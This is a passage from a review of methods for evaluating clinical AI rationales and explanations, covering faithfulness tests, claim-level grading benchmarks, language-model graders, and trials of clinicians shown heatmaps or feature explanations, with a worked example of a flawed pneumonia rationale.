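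Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that correct exam answers only weakly predict correct answers on real cases, and that models can rank in the opposite order on the two. They say faithfulness is the least well covered part of evaluating clinical reasoning, and they found only one clinical ablation study, which also used multiple-choice questions. Their search was not exhaustive, since Afolabi's and Bolla's teams had each run one, but neither study fills the gap in testing on patient records.

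A hospital record would make ablation harder. The woman's fever might appear in the ambulance notes, the nursing chart and the doctor's summary, so a tester would have to remove every mention of it and anything that implied it, such as a prescription for paracetamol. Later entries can also correct earlier ones. If a second radiologist decides that the consolidation is an old scar, deleting that correction changes the medical meaning of the whole record.

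Most of the models tested are old or small by current standards. The 11 models used to measure the chain-decoupling rate have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Lopez and colleagues used the newest models of any study here, but developers have since released successors to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results show no simple trend that would predict how those successors behave. More reasoning before the answer made GPT-5 less vulnerable to misleading notes but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Xu and colleagues' study, a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length had a lower decoupling rate than most, but it still changed its answer without mentioning the edit in 36 percent of cases. A developer that updates the model behind a clinical product would therefore need to rerun the tests.

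## Grading what a rationale says

An expert can also judge a rationale without running the model again, using the text, the patient's record and some medical knowledge. She decides whether each statement is true, whether anything important is missing, and whether the cited sources support the claims. This measures medical correctness. Some scales for it come from medical schools, and others were written for language models. A second language model now often does the grading.

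### Eight claims about one patient

Suppose that the record of the 82-year-old woman with respiratory failure also shows a history of heart failure, swollen ankles and a past life-threatening reaction to penicillin. The AI labels her as having pneumonia and displays this invented rationale:

"This 82-year-old has low oxygen, a temperature of 38.7 °C and a raised white-cell count. Her X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe. Consolidation with fever suggests pneumonia, and the white-cell count makes a bacterial cause more likely [link to a guideline]. She has no drug allergies, so amoxicillin is safe."

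A grader splits the rationale into claims and checks each one separately. Each claim has a weight from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), based on how much harm an error in it could do.

| Claim | Checked against | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is 82 | Record | True | 1 |
| Her oxygen is low | Monitor readings | True | 3 |
| Her temperature is 38.7 °C | Nursing chart | True | 3 |
| Her white-cell count is raised | Blood test | True | 2 |
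| The X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe | X-ray | True | 5 |
| Consolidation with fever suggests pneumonia | Medical knowledge | True | 4 |
| The white-cell count makes a bacterial cause more likely | Medical knowledge and the linked guideline | True, but the guideline does not mention it | 2 |
| She has no drug allergies, so amoxicillin is safe | Allergy list | False and possibly fatal, because amoxicillin is a penicillin | 5 |

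Seven of the eight claims are true, so the score is 88 percent. A rationale that got only her age wrong would also score 88 percent. Weighting the claims separates the two, but not by much. The dangerous rationale gets 20 of 25 points (80 percent) and the harmless one gets 24 (96 percent). Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend a cap for safety-critical omissions, so that points earned elsewhere cannot make up for one. The same cap would also work for dangerous false claims. The score also depends on how the grader splits the text. Dividing the last sentence into "no drug allergies" and "amoxicillin is safe" would lower the unweighted score to 78 percent.

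To measure completeness, an expert lists the points the rationale should have covered. These could include the low oxygen, fever, white-cell count, consolidation, their link to pneumonia, the history of heart failure, the swollen ankles and the penicillin allergy. The rationale covers five of the eight, so its completeness is 63 percent. Two of the three missing points are the reasons to consider heart failure.

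### Scales for trainee doctors' notes

Medical teachers have long graded written reasoning. They use the IDEA scale to grade four parts of students' admission notes: an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis (a list of the possible illnesses), an explanation of the reasoning, and the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues report intraclass correlations of 0.53 to 0.64 for the scale. This measure of reliability estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the notes rather than from the graders, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Scores in this range are reliable enough for feedback but not for high-stakes decisions. A later version, Revised-IDEA, reached 0.84 on the admission notes of residents and fellows.

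Nobody has yet established that Revised-IDEA is as reliable for text from a language model, and a good score may not mean the same thing. A trainee who writes a ranked list with an explanation for each item has usually had to think about the case, but a language model can produce that format for almost any diagnosis.

In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, researchers at two institutions developed AI graders for doctors' admission notes, using part of Revised-IDEA. Early experiments suggested that the available models would struggle to tell the explanation of the leading diagnosis from that of the alternatives, so the researchers gave both a single combined score from 0 to 2. This made automated grading easier, but a low score no longer shows which explanation was weak. For the example patient, a weak explanation of the alternatives could mean that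 heart failure was missed.

### Scoring the steps of an argument

MedR-Bench applies claim-by-claim checking to 1,453 cases from published case reports. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, had GPT-4o sort each step of a model's reasoning into one of four types: a restatement of the case, a repetition, an irrelevance, or reasoning that adds something. Only the last type counts as effective. GPT-4o then searched the web for medical information about each effective step and judged whether the step agreed with it. Two of the resulting scores are:

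factuality = correct effective steps / all effective steps

completeness = reference steps found in the model's text / all reference steps

The reference steps come from the discussion in each case report. When the five models in the study made a diagnosis with all the test results, factuality ranged from 84 percent for Qwen-QwQ to 98 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Completeness was mostly between 70 and 80 percent, so the models left out necessary steps more often than they wrote false ones. For most models, factuality was lower when some test results were missing.

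The factuality score can miss errors about the patient, which matters in clinical use. GPT-4o compared steps with general medical web pages, not with the patient's record, and it did not check restatements of the case at all. The claim that the woman has no drug allergies could therefore pass. High factuality also did not guarantee a good plan. In treatment planning, most models scored above 95 percent for factuality, but at best about 31 percent of their plans matched the reference. Some of the other plans may have been acceptable, since many diseases have more than one reasonable treatment.

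*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult exam-style questions with step-by-step rationales written by physicians. Two physicians worked on each question and a third settled disagreements. A model's score is the share of the physicians' steps that its rationale supports. Medical experts using a similar method gave twelve models average scores between 0.45 and 0.76.

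This measures only completeness. A rationale that covers every expert step and then adds that amoxicillin is safe would get full marks, because the formula doesn't penalize extra false claims.

### Right answers with flawed rationales

*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin et al., 2024) showed early on that a model can answer accurately and still give flawed rationales. The study tested GPT-4 with vision, which OpenAI has long since replaced, on picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right answer 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for physicians. But when its answer was right, its rationale was flawed in 35.5 percent of cases, most often because it misdescribed the image.

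Those percentages are weak evidence about current models, but later models have shown the same mismatch. On MedThink-Bench, MedGemma-27B had the highest rationale score of the twelve models but answered only 38 percent of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate at 69 percent, with a lower rationale score. Zhou and colleagues found both correct answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with partly valid reasoning. MedThink-Bench does not penalize false claims, which may also have widened the gap between rationale scores and accuracy, since a long rationale can earn points for valid steps even when its conclusion is wrong.

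### Whether citations support the claims

A link to a guideline makes a claim look verified, so graders also need to open the link. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that automates this. It splits a model's answer into statements, retrieves the cited sources, and has a language model judge whether they support each statement.

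The researchers tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 percent of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. Doctors who independently checked a sample came to similar conclusions.

An unsupported statement can still be true. The claim about the woman's white-cell count is true, but a clinician who followed the link would waste time and find nothing about it. It is more dangerous when a source supports a statement that does not apply to the patient. A guideline may well recommend amoxicillin for pneumonia, and that recommendation would pass a citation check, which does not cover the woman's allergy list.

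### Critical points that models missed

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives some errors more weight than others. Physicians wrote a separate list of weighted criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations, and a model can lose points for harmful content. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) report in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* that 262 physicians took part and that the best model in the original evaluation scored 0.60 overall and 0.32 on the 1,000 hardest conversations. Because HealthBench grades whole answers, an answer can score well even if it contains a poor argument.

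Ismail and colleagues wrote a much smaller and harder test. Clinicians described five emergencies or complex cases, drafted an ideal response to each, and turned these into 184 criteria with weights from 1 to 5. Experts then graded responses from three leading models of early 2026. This is how often each model met the criteria:

| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
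|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The three models met only 32.4 to 41.7 percent of the 108 critical criteria, and all three failed the same 55. They met 38.8 to 44.8 percent of the criteria in a different grouping, those the researchers had tagged as concerning safety. In one case, a patient was admitted with heart failure, but a later blood test showed that a marker of strain on the heart had fallen by almost half. All three models kept to the admission diagnosis and missed this evidence against ongoing fluid overload.

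Ismail and colleagues call the pattern an inversion of clinical priority, because the models did best on what mattered least. The table supports only the weaker claim that the models did well on a few trivial criteria and poorly on all the others, whether moderately important or critical. Only 11 criteria have a weight below 3, and the results don't decline consistently from weight 3 to weight 5.

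The figures are also low partly because the researchers kept a case only if the three models averaged below 0.60 on it, so the results do not estimate how often models miss critical points in ordinary work. One case, a twin pregnancy with asthma and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. In the other four cases, no model met 22 of the 70 critical criteria, or 31 percent.

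A missed criterion does not always endanger the patient. In the pregnancy case, experts wanted the models to describe the drug labetalol as a relative contraindication in asthma and to weigh its benefit against the risk to the patient's breathing. The models instead described it as contraindicated. That could deprive her of a useful drug, but it would at least alert the clinician to the risk. Hospitals that use such a checklist should look at the failed items as well as the pass rate.

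### Whether a language model can grade another

Experts took about 62 hours to grade the rationales on MedThink-Bench, while GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost less than a dollar. The quality of a model's grades depends mostly on whether it has the physicians' steps to compare with. With those steps, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model had written the rationales. Without them, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, and GPT-4o-mini gave every model a high score, from 0.82 to 0.91. Some very small grading models scored rationales too high even with the physicians' steps.

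A language model can therefore apply an expert's answer key reasonably well, but it is a poor substitute for the expert in writing one. This makes automated grading practical for testing a product on prepared cases before a hospital buys it. It is much less suitable for checking rationales about new patients, for whom nobody has written a key.

The published reliability figures are hard to compare because they use different statistics.

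| Instrument | Who or what was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA | Human graders with each other | Intraclass correlation 0.53 to 0.64 |
| Revised-IDEA | Human graders with each other | Intraclass correlation 0.84 |
| MedR-Bench | GPT-4o's verdicts with human checks | 99% correct on factuality, 90% on completeness |
| MedThink-Bench | GPT-4o-mini, with an answer key, and experts | Correlation 0.68 to 0.87 |
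| HealthBench | Automated grader with physicians | Macro-F1 0.709, where guessing gives 0.50 |
| Ismail's five cases | Three automated graders with experts | 92.8 to 94.6% agreement |

Percent agreement can be high simply because one verdict is much more common than the other. Most steps in MedR-Bench were true, so a grader that called every step true would usually be right. GPT-4o's 99 percent agreement, on a sample of 100, therefore doesn't show how many of the rare false steps it would catch, and those are the ones that matter for safety.

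Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Ismail and colleagues' study, experts marked about 38 percent of the criteria as met. If the automated graders marked the same share as met, they would agree with the experts about 53 percent of the time by chance (0.38² + 0.62²). Correcting the observed agreement of 92.8 to 94.6 percent for chance then gives a kappa of roughly 0.85 to 0.89, which is still high. However, the researchers asked an expert to reconsider when at least two automated graders disagreed with them, which could have raised agreement if it was calculated afterwards. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 automated graders, mostly outside medicine, in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

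Experts are an imperfect standard too. Ismail and colleagues cite MedHELM, a large set of clinical tasks on which clinicians agreed with each other at an intraclass correlation of 0.43. A panel of language models matched that low level of agreement, at 0.47 with the clinicians.

### Physicians and lay readers

Afolabi and colleagues compared how experts and lay people rate the same text. They took 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit and had three models write a short answer to each. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers on five-point scales, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The physicians rated medical qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were.

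| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Potential harm (physicians) | Trustworthiness (lay people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 3.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 3.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 3.83 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the models, more than a full point on completeness, but the lay people trusted all three about equally. The correlations give little support to Afolabi and colleagues' description of the two groups as generally aligned. Of the 45 they calculated between physicians' and lay people's ratings, eight were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Two of the eight were negative. Lay people found GPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate or more complete. The correlation between lay trust and medical accuracy was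 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for GPT-5.

Part of the problem is that raters in each group disagreed among themselves. The intraclass correlation for a whole panel's average rating was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people. The standard conversion gives about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay person. With panels this unreliable, the correlation between the groups would reach only about 0.5 even if they judged by identical standards. Gemini's 0.47 is close to that maximum, and the lower correlations are uncertain because there were only 30 questions per model. The study cannot show how well lay trust tracks accuracy, and it gives developers no basis for using patients' trust as a measure of correctness.

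Yes-or-no questions might have produced more agreement than five-point scales. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which switching to yes-or-no questions considerably increased agreement among twelve automated graders, although the study did not correct for agreement by chance.

### A perfect rationale for an unfaithful answer

If the developer corrected the allergy claim in the example rationale, added the history of heart failure and fixed the citation, the text would get full marks on any of these scales, even if the model had based its label on bone density. Afolabi and colleagues describe their physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only questions and answers. The team's evidence on faithfulness comes from its ablation and hint tests.

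For many decisions, a clinician can ignore the difference. If she can check the consolidation, the fever and the allergy list herself, and those facts justify treatment, the patient should get the same treatment regardless of what produced the label.

Faithfulness matters when a clinician relies on the label for more than the stated facts can prove. The woman's findings could fit pneumonia, heart failure or both. A clinician who has confirmed every finding may still be unsure and let the AI's answer decide the matter, assuming that the model weighed the findings against each other. If the label came from bone density, the model did not weigh them. Faithfulness also matters if a radiologist later decides that the consolidation is an old scar. The clinician then knows that one of the stated reasons no longer holds, but she cannot tell from the text whether the model's answer ever depended on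 it.

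## Experiments with clinicians shown heatmaps and feature scores

A faithful explanation can still leave a clinician's decisions unchanged, or make them worse. Almost all the experiments that test this are vignette studies, so the clinicians know that their mistakes won't harm a patient.

### Counting helpful and harmful switches

The most informative design records each decision twice, before and after the clinician sees the AI output. A helpful switch is a change from a wrong decision to a right one after right advice. A harmful switch is a change from a right decision to a wrong one after wrong advice. Researchers can then calculate three rates:

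helpful switch rate = helpful switches / cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right

harmful switch rate = harmful switches / cases in which the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong

wrong advice accepted = final decisions that match wrong advice / all cases with wrong advice

The last rate is the easiest to collect because it doesn't require a first decision made without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's reading of a breast image matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This measure also counts cases in which the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

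In an invented example, clinicians make 100 yes-or-no decisions about pneumonia. They are right in 70 cases before they see the AI output, and the AI is right in 80. The table compares two ways of showing the clinicians the same advice.

| | Cases | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician first right, AI right | 58 | 58 stay right | 58 stay right |
| Clinician first wrong, AI right | 22 | 11 helpful switches | 17 helpful switches |
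| Clinician first right, AI wrong | 12 | 3 harmful switches | 6 harmful switches |
| Both wrong | 8 | 8 stay wrong | 8 stay wrong |
| **Final decisions right** | 100 | 78 | 81 |
| **Wrong advice accepted** | 20 | 11 (55%) | 14 (70%) |

The explanation adds three right decisions but also doubles the harmful switch rate, from 25 to 50 percent. A researcher who reported only average accuracy would call the explanation a success.

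The gain in average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In the example, clinicians who see the explanation make 6 more right decisions for every 80 cases in which the AI is right, and 3 fewer for every 20 in which it is wrong. At those rates, the explanation would lower accuracy in any hospital where the AI was right less than two-thirds of the time. Average accuracy in a trial therefore applies only to the mix of right and wrong advice that the researchers chose.

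For drug doses, which have no simple right or wrong, researchers can measure how far the advice moved the clinician:

influence of advice = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 200 ml and gives 150 ml has a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The score does not measure whether changing the dose was good for the patient.

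Asking clinicians for a first decision can change their behaviour, because they may defend an answer they have committed to. Many trials avoid this by comparing different groups of clinicians or different cases. These trials can measure average effects but not how often individual clinicians change their answers.

### Wrong advice without an explanation

Clinicians accept a lot of wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this in mammography, in one of the experiments that Sánchez appraises. For each image, the 27 radiologists saw an AI's unexplained suggestion for the BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Of 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

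| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The comparison cannot show how many of the errors would also have occurred if the radiologists had read the same images without AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* addressed that problem by having nine readers assess 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm, a weak bulge that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed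 at 19 for very experienced readers, though that group was too small to establish that experts are unaffected. The marks showed the AI's recommendation without a reason for it, so this study also measures automation bias without an explanation.

### The Michigan trial of biased models

The Michigan team's trial of 457 clinicians tested whether heatmaps reduce this kind of harm. Between April 2022 and January 2023, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged the cause of each patient's respiratory failure from the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

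The clinicians first saw two vignettes without AI, and their baseline accuracy on these was 73.0 percent. They then saw six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The table gives the change from baseline in percentage points, with the 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

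| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | about 76% |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | about 77% |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | about 62% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | about 64% |

The biased models lowered accuracy much more than the standard models raised it. Without heatmaps, AI advice would lower average accuracy if more than about 20 percent of it came from the biased models. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33 percent, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

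When the advice was biased, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (interval −2.7 to +7.2). The researchers concluded that heatmaps did not mitigate the harm, but a more careful reading is that the trial did not establish whether they did. The interval includes a small additional harm, no effect, and a benefit large enough to undo more than half of the 11.3-point loss. It does make it unlikely that heatmaps remove most of the harm, which a safeguard for patients would need to do.

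The trial was in one respect a fair test of the argument that heatmaps help clinicians catch errors, because a heatmap over bone should look odd to anyone searching for pneumonia. An ordinary mistake may be harder to notice, because the heatmap can lie over the lung as usual.

### How large a trial would have to be

The published interval is enough for a rough estimate of the sample needed to detect a 2.3-point benefit. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, was

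(7.2 + 2.7) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 2.53 points.

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The smallest benefit that the Michigan trial could reliably detect was therefore

2.8 × 2.53 ≈ 7.1 points.

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, a trial of the same design would need about

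457 × (7.1 / 2.3)² ≈ 4,300 clinicians

to detect a benefit of 2.3 points. For a 90 percent chance, it would need about 5,800. Showing each clinician more than three biased predictions would reduce the number, but a vignette study full of strange advice would also teach participants to distrust the AI.

By this calculation, a study of a few dozen clinicians that finds no significant effect of an explanation when the AI's advice is wrong is only weak evidence that the explanation has no effect. Even a real benefit of 2.3 points would leave clinicians about 9 points below their unaided accuracy, so hospitals might do better to look for safeguards with larger effects than to fund a trial large enough to detect this one.

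### Explanations that point to a place

Explanations have looked more useful in tasks where the difficulty is finding something in an image. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, randomly assigned radiologists to see either an AI score or the same score with a heatmap. Each radiologist decided whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, which can be small and easy to overlook. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with lesions and on images without them, was 4.7 percentage points higher with heatmaps (interval 1.1 to 8.3). In a parallel experiment, factory workers checking circuit boards for defects gained 7.7 points.

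This is good evidence that a heatmap can help, because the two groups received identical advice and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. Only seven of the X-rays contained a lesion, so each of those seven counted for about 7 points of a radiologist's balanced accuracy. If the whole gain in accuracy came from finding more lesions, it would amount to about two more for every three radiologists.

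The AI's published accuracy also implies that it made only about five errors in the 50 images, missing two lesions and raising three false alarms. Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help radiologists both follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. With so few errors, a good average result depends mainly on radiologists following correct advice.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which physicians saw only correct advice. The researchers recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each participant saw eight X-rays with written findings and a diagnosis. Half the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area said to have determined the diagnosis. A senior radiologist on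 the research team had prepared all the advice, including the arrows, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI and others that it came from a radiologist, Dr S. Johnson.

After the researchers excluded two cases that had no arrows, the non-radiologists were 5.7 percentage points more accurate with arrows than without. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already right nearly every time. On the hardest case, arrows seemed to help them considerably.

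The advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment was always correct, so they counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. A physician who accepted all of it without opening an X-ray would have scored 100 percent. This measure can't show whether the arrows helped physicians see the disease or made them more willing to agree. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and the researchers suspect that participants in this one would have failed too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, because that pilot also used only cases with correct advice.

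Arrows drawn by a radiologist are also an idealised explanation. They are medically correct, but they cannot be faithful to an AI because there was no AI. A product whose heatmap misses the lesion might do worse than the arrows did.

A heatmap does not always improve accuracy much, even when the disease has a clear location. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

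One reason for the mixed results may be that heatmaps are more useful for some clinical questions than others. A heatmap can help a radiologist find a small lesion by showing where to look, but it does not show whether a white area is consolidation or fluid. No trial has tested this explanation directly by giving the same clinicians the same type of heatmap for both kinds of question.

### Explanations built from dermatologists' criteria

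Naming the finding as well as showing its location should fill that gap. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their AI searches magnified photographs of moles for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of the features that suggest cancer. The screen lists the features and outlines each one on the image. A fixed rule derives the diagnosis from this list, so that part of the model is readable in the way Rudin recommends, although a neural network still detects the features.

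In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. Their mean balanced accuracy rose from 66.2 percent without AI to 72.3 percent with the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often once they saw its reasons (79.5 percent of images, up from 77.1 percent), a statistically significant increase. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose more, from 63 to 67.9 percent, but this increase was not significant (interval −1.2 to +10.9 points). It is in the same direction as in the invented example, where an explanation makes both right and wrong advice more persuasive, while the Michigan estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Neither estimate is precise enough to show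 whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong advice.

The follow-up study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) had a better result. It used an improved AI and showed only the explanation in which the AI was most confident, whereas the earlier version had shown all of them. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images. Their mean accuracy was 79.9 percent with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7 percent with the explanation, a significant gain of 2.8 points, or a little under half an image per dermatologist. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

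In both melanoma studies, the dermatologists always saw the AI's advice on the images without explanations first and with explanations second, so some of the gain could come from practice or a second look. The researchers reply that physicians have limited memory for medical images. That makes it less likely that participants remembered individual moles, but it doesn't rule out a general improvement at the task or a change in how carefully they worked. Showing half the dermatologists the explained version first would have addressed the problem.

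In the last phase of the earlier study, clinicians also saw both the AI's confidence and its reasons, so either could have caused any effect. The follow-up's eye-tracking data show that dermatologists put in more effort when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not it explained its advice. Without explanations, their gaze settled on a point about 20 times per image when they disagreed and 14 times when they agreed. With explanations, the figures were 23 and 17.

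### Drug doses in intensive care

Feature scores have had less testing with clinicians than heatmaps. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: the record alone, the record with other doctors' past doses, the record with an AI recommendation, and the record with the recommendation and its five most important variables.

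The AI recommendation changed doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with the doses they chose from the record alone. With the explanation added, the average change was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses changed by the same amount with and without the explanation. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition.

These figures measure how much doctors were influenced but not whether the influence was useful, because nobody knows the best dose for such patients. An explanation might also help without changing the average shift, if it made doctors follow good doses and reject bad ones.

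The explanation was a poor basis for judging a dose. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The five variables in the explanation were those on which the patient most resembled the typical member of her group. They showed why the AI had put her in that group but not why the group should receive a particular dose, so the result is weak evidence about feature scores that explain the recommendation directly. Some doctors also commented that the variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

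Cases in which the recommendation is clearly wrong would give better evidence on unsafe doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used such cases. Nineteen intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin in a simulation suite while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. The physicians examined the "patient", read the charts and told a nurse their doses. A screen then showed a safe or unsafe recommendation, made up by the researchers, with four explanations beside it: similar training cases, the expected advantage of the recommended dose, a mortality estimate and the most important variables. The physicians could keep or change their doses after seeing the screen.

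If physicians use explanations to catch errors, they should look at the explanations more when the advice is unsafe. They did look more at the AI screen as a whole, averaging 962 gaze fixations with unsafe advice and 704 with safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference.

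The physicians' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the safe ones by only 0.04, so the physicians did not simply copy unsafe advice. For fluid, the differences were similar, at 155 ml an hour for unsafe recommendations and 171 for safe ones. Every physician saw the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations affected these doses. Another simulation study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, found that physicians changed at least one dose after seeing the AI's advice in 105 of 228 trials (46 percent), but this willingness to change is useful only if it depends on the quality of the advice.

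A study that Nagendran and colleagues cite tested that more directly. Clinicians used a tool that recommended antidepressants, and explanations did not protect them from recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made poor.

### Which trials isolate the explanation

The table shows which trials tested the same advice with and without an explanation. Differences are in percentage points, and asterisks mark those that were statistically significant.

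| Trial | Comparison with the same advice unexplained | Wrong advice | Accuracy gained from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan team | Yes, in random groups | Three vignettes from biased models | 1.5 with standard models, 2.3 with biased models |
| Senoner and colleagues | Yes, in random groups | About 5 of 50 images | 4.7* |
| Gaube and colleagues | Yes, on randomly chosen cases | None | 5.7* for non-radiologists, 3.4 for radiologists |
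| Chanda and colleagues, first study | Yes, but always shown first | Yes | 0.9 |
| Chanda and colleagues, follow-up | Yes, but always shown first | Yes | 2.8* |
| Nagendran and colleagues, dose study | Yes, with different doctors for each patient | No agreed right dose | Not measurable |
| Nagendran and colleagues, eye tracking | No | Yes | Not measurable |

The 1.5-point figure for the Michigan trial is the difference between the two published gains. The researchers did not report a separate test of that difference.

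All the estimates are positive, so it would be wrong to conclude that these explanations are generally useless. But the largest gains come from trials in which the advice was always or nearly always right. To tell whether explanations improve clinicians' judgement or make them defer more to the advice, researchers need to report results for right and wrong advice separately and include enough wrong advice to measure its effect.

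### Trust and confidence

Explanations can affect clinicians' confidence and trust more than their accuracy. In the first melanoma study, adding the explanation significantly raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, by an average of 12 percent, and their trust in the AI, by 18 percent, but did not clearly improve their accuracy.

The clinicians trusted the AI equally when it reported high and low confidence, with average scores of 6.95 and 6.96 out of 10. More trust would be welcome if it went to the AI's better answers, but this result suggests that it did not. The clinicians did tend to trust a melanoma diagnosis more when the AI cited the same features that they had picked themselves. That is reasonable, but agreement measures an explanation's plausibility, and two readers who agree on the features can both misdiagnose the mole.

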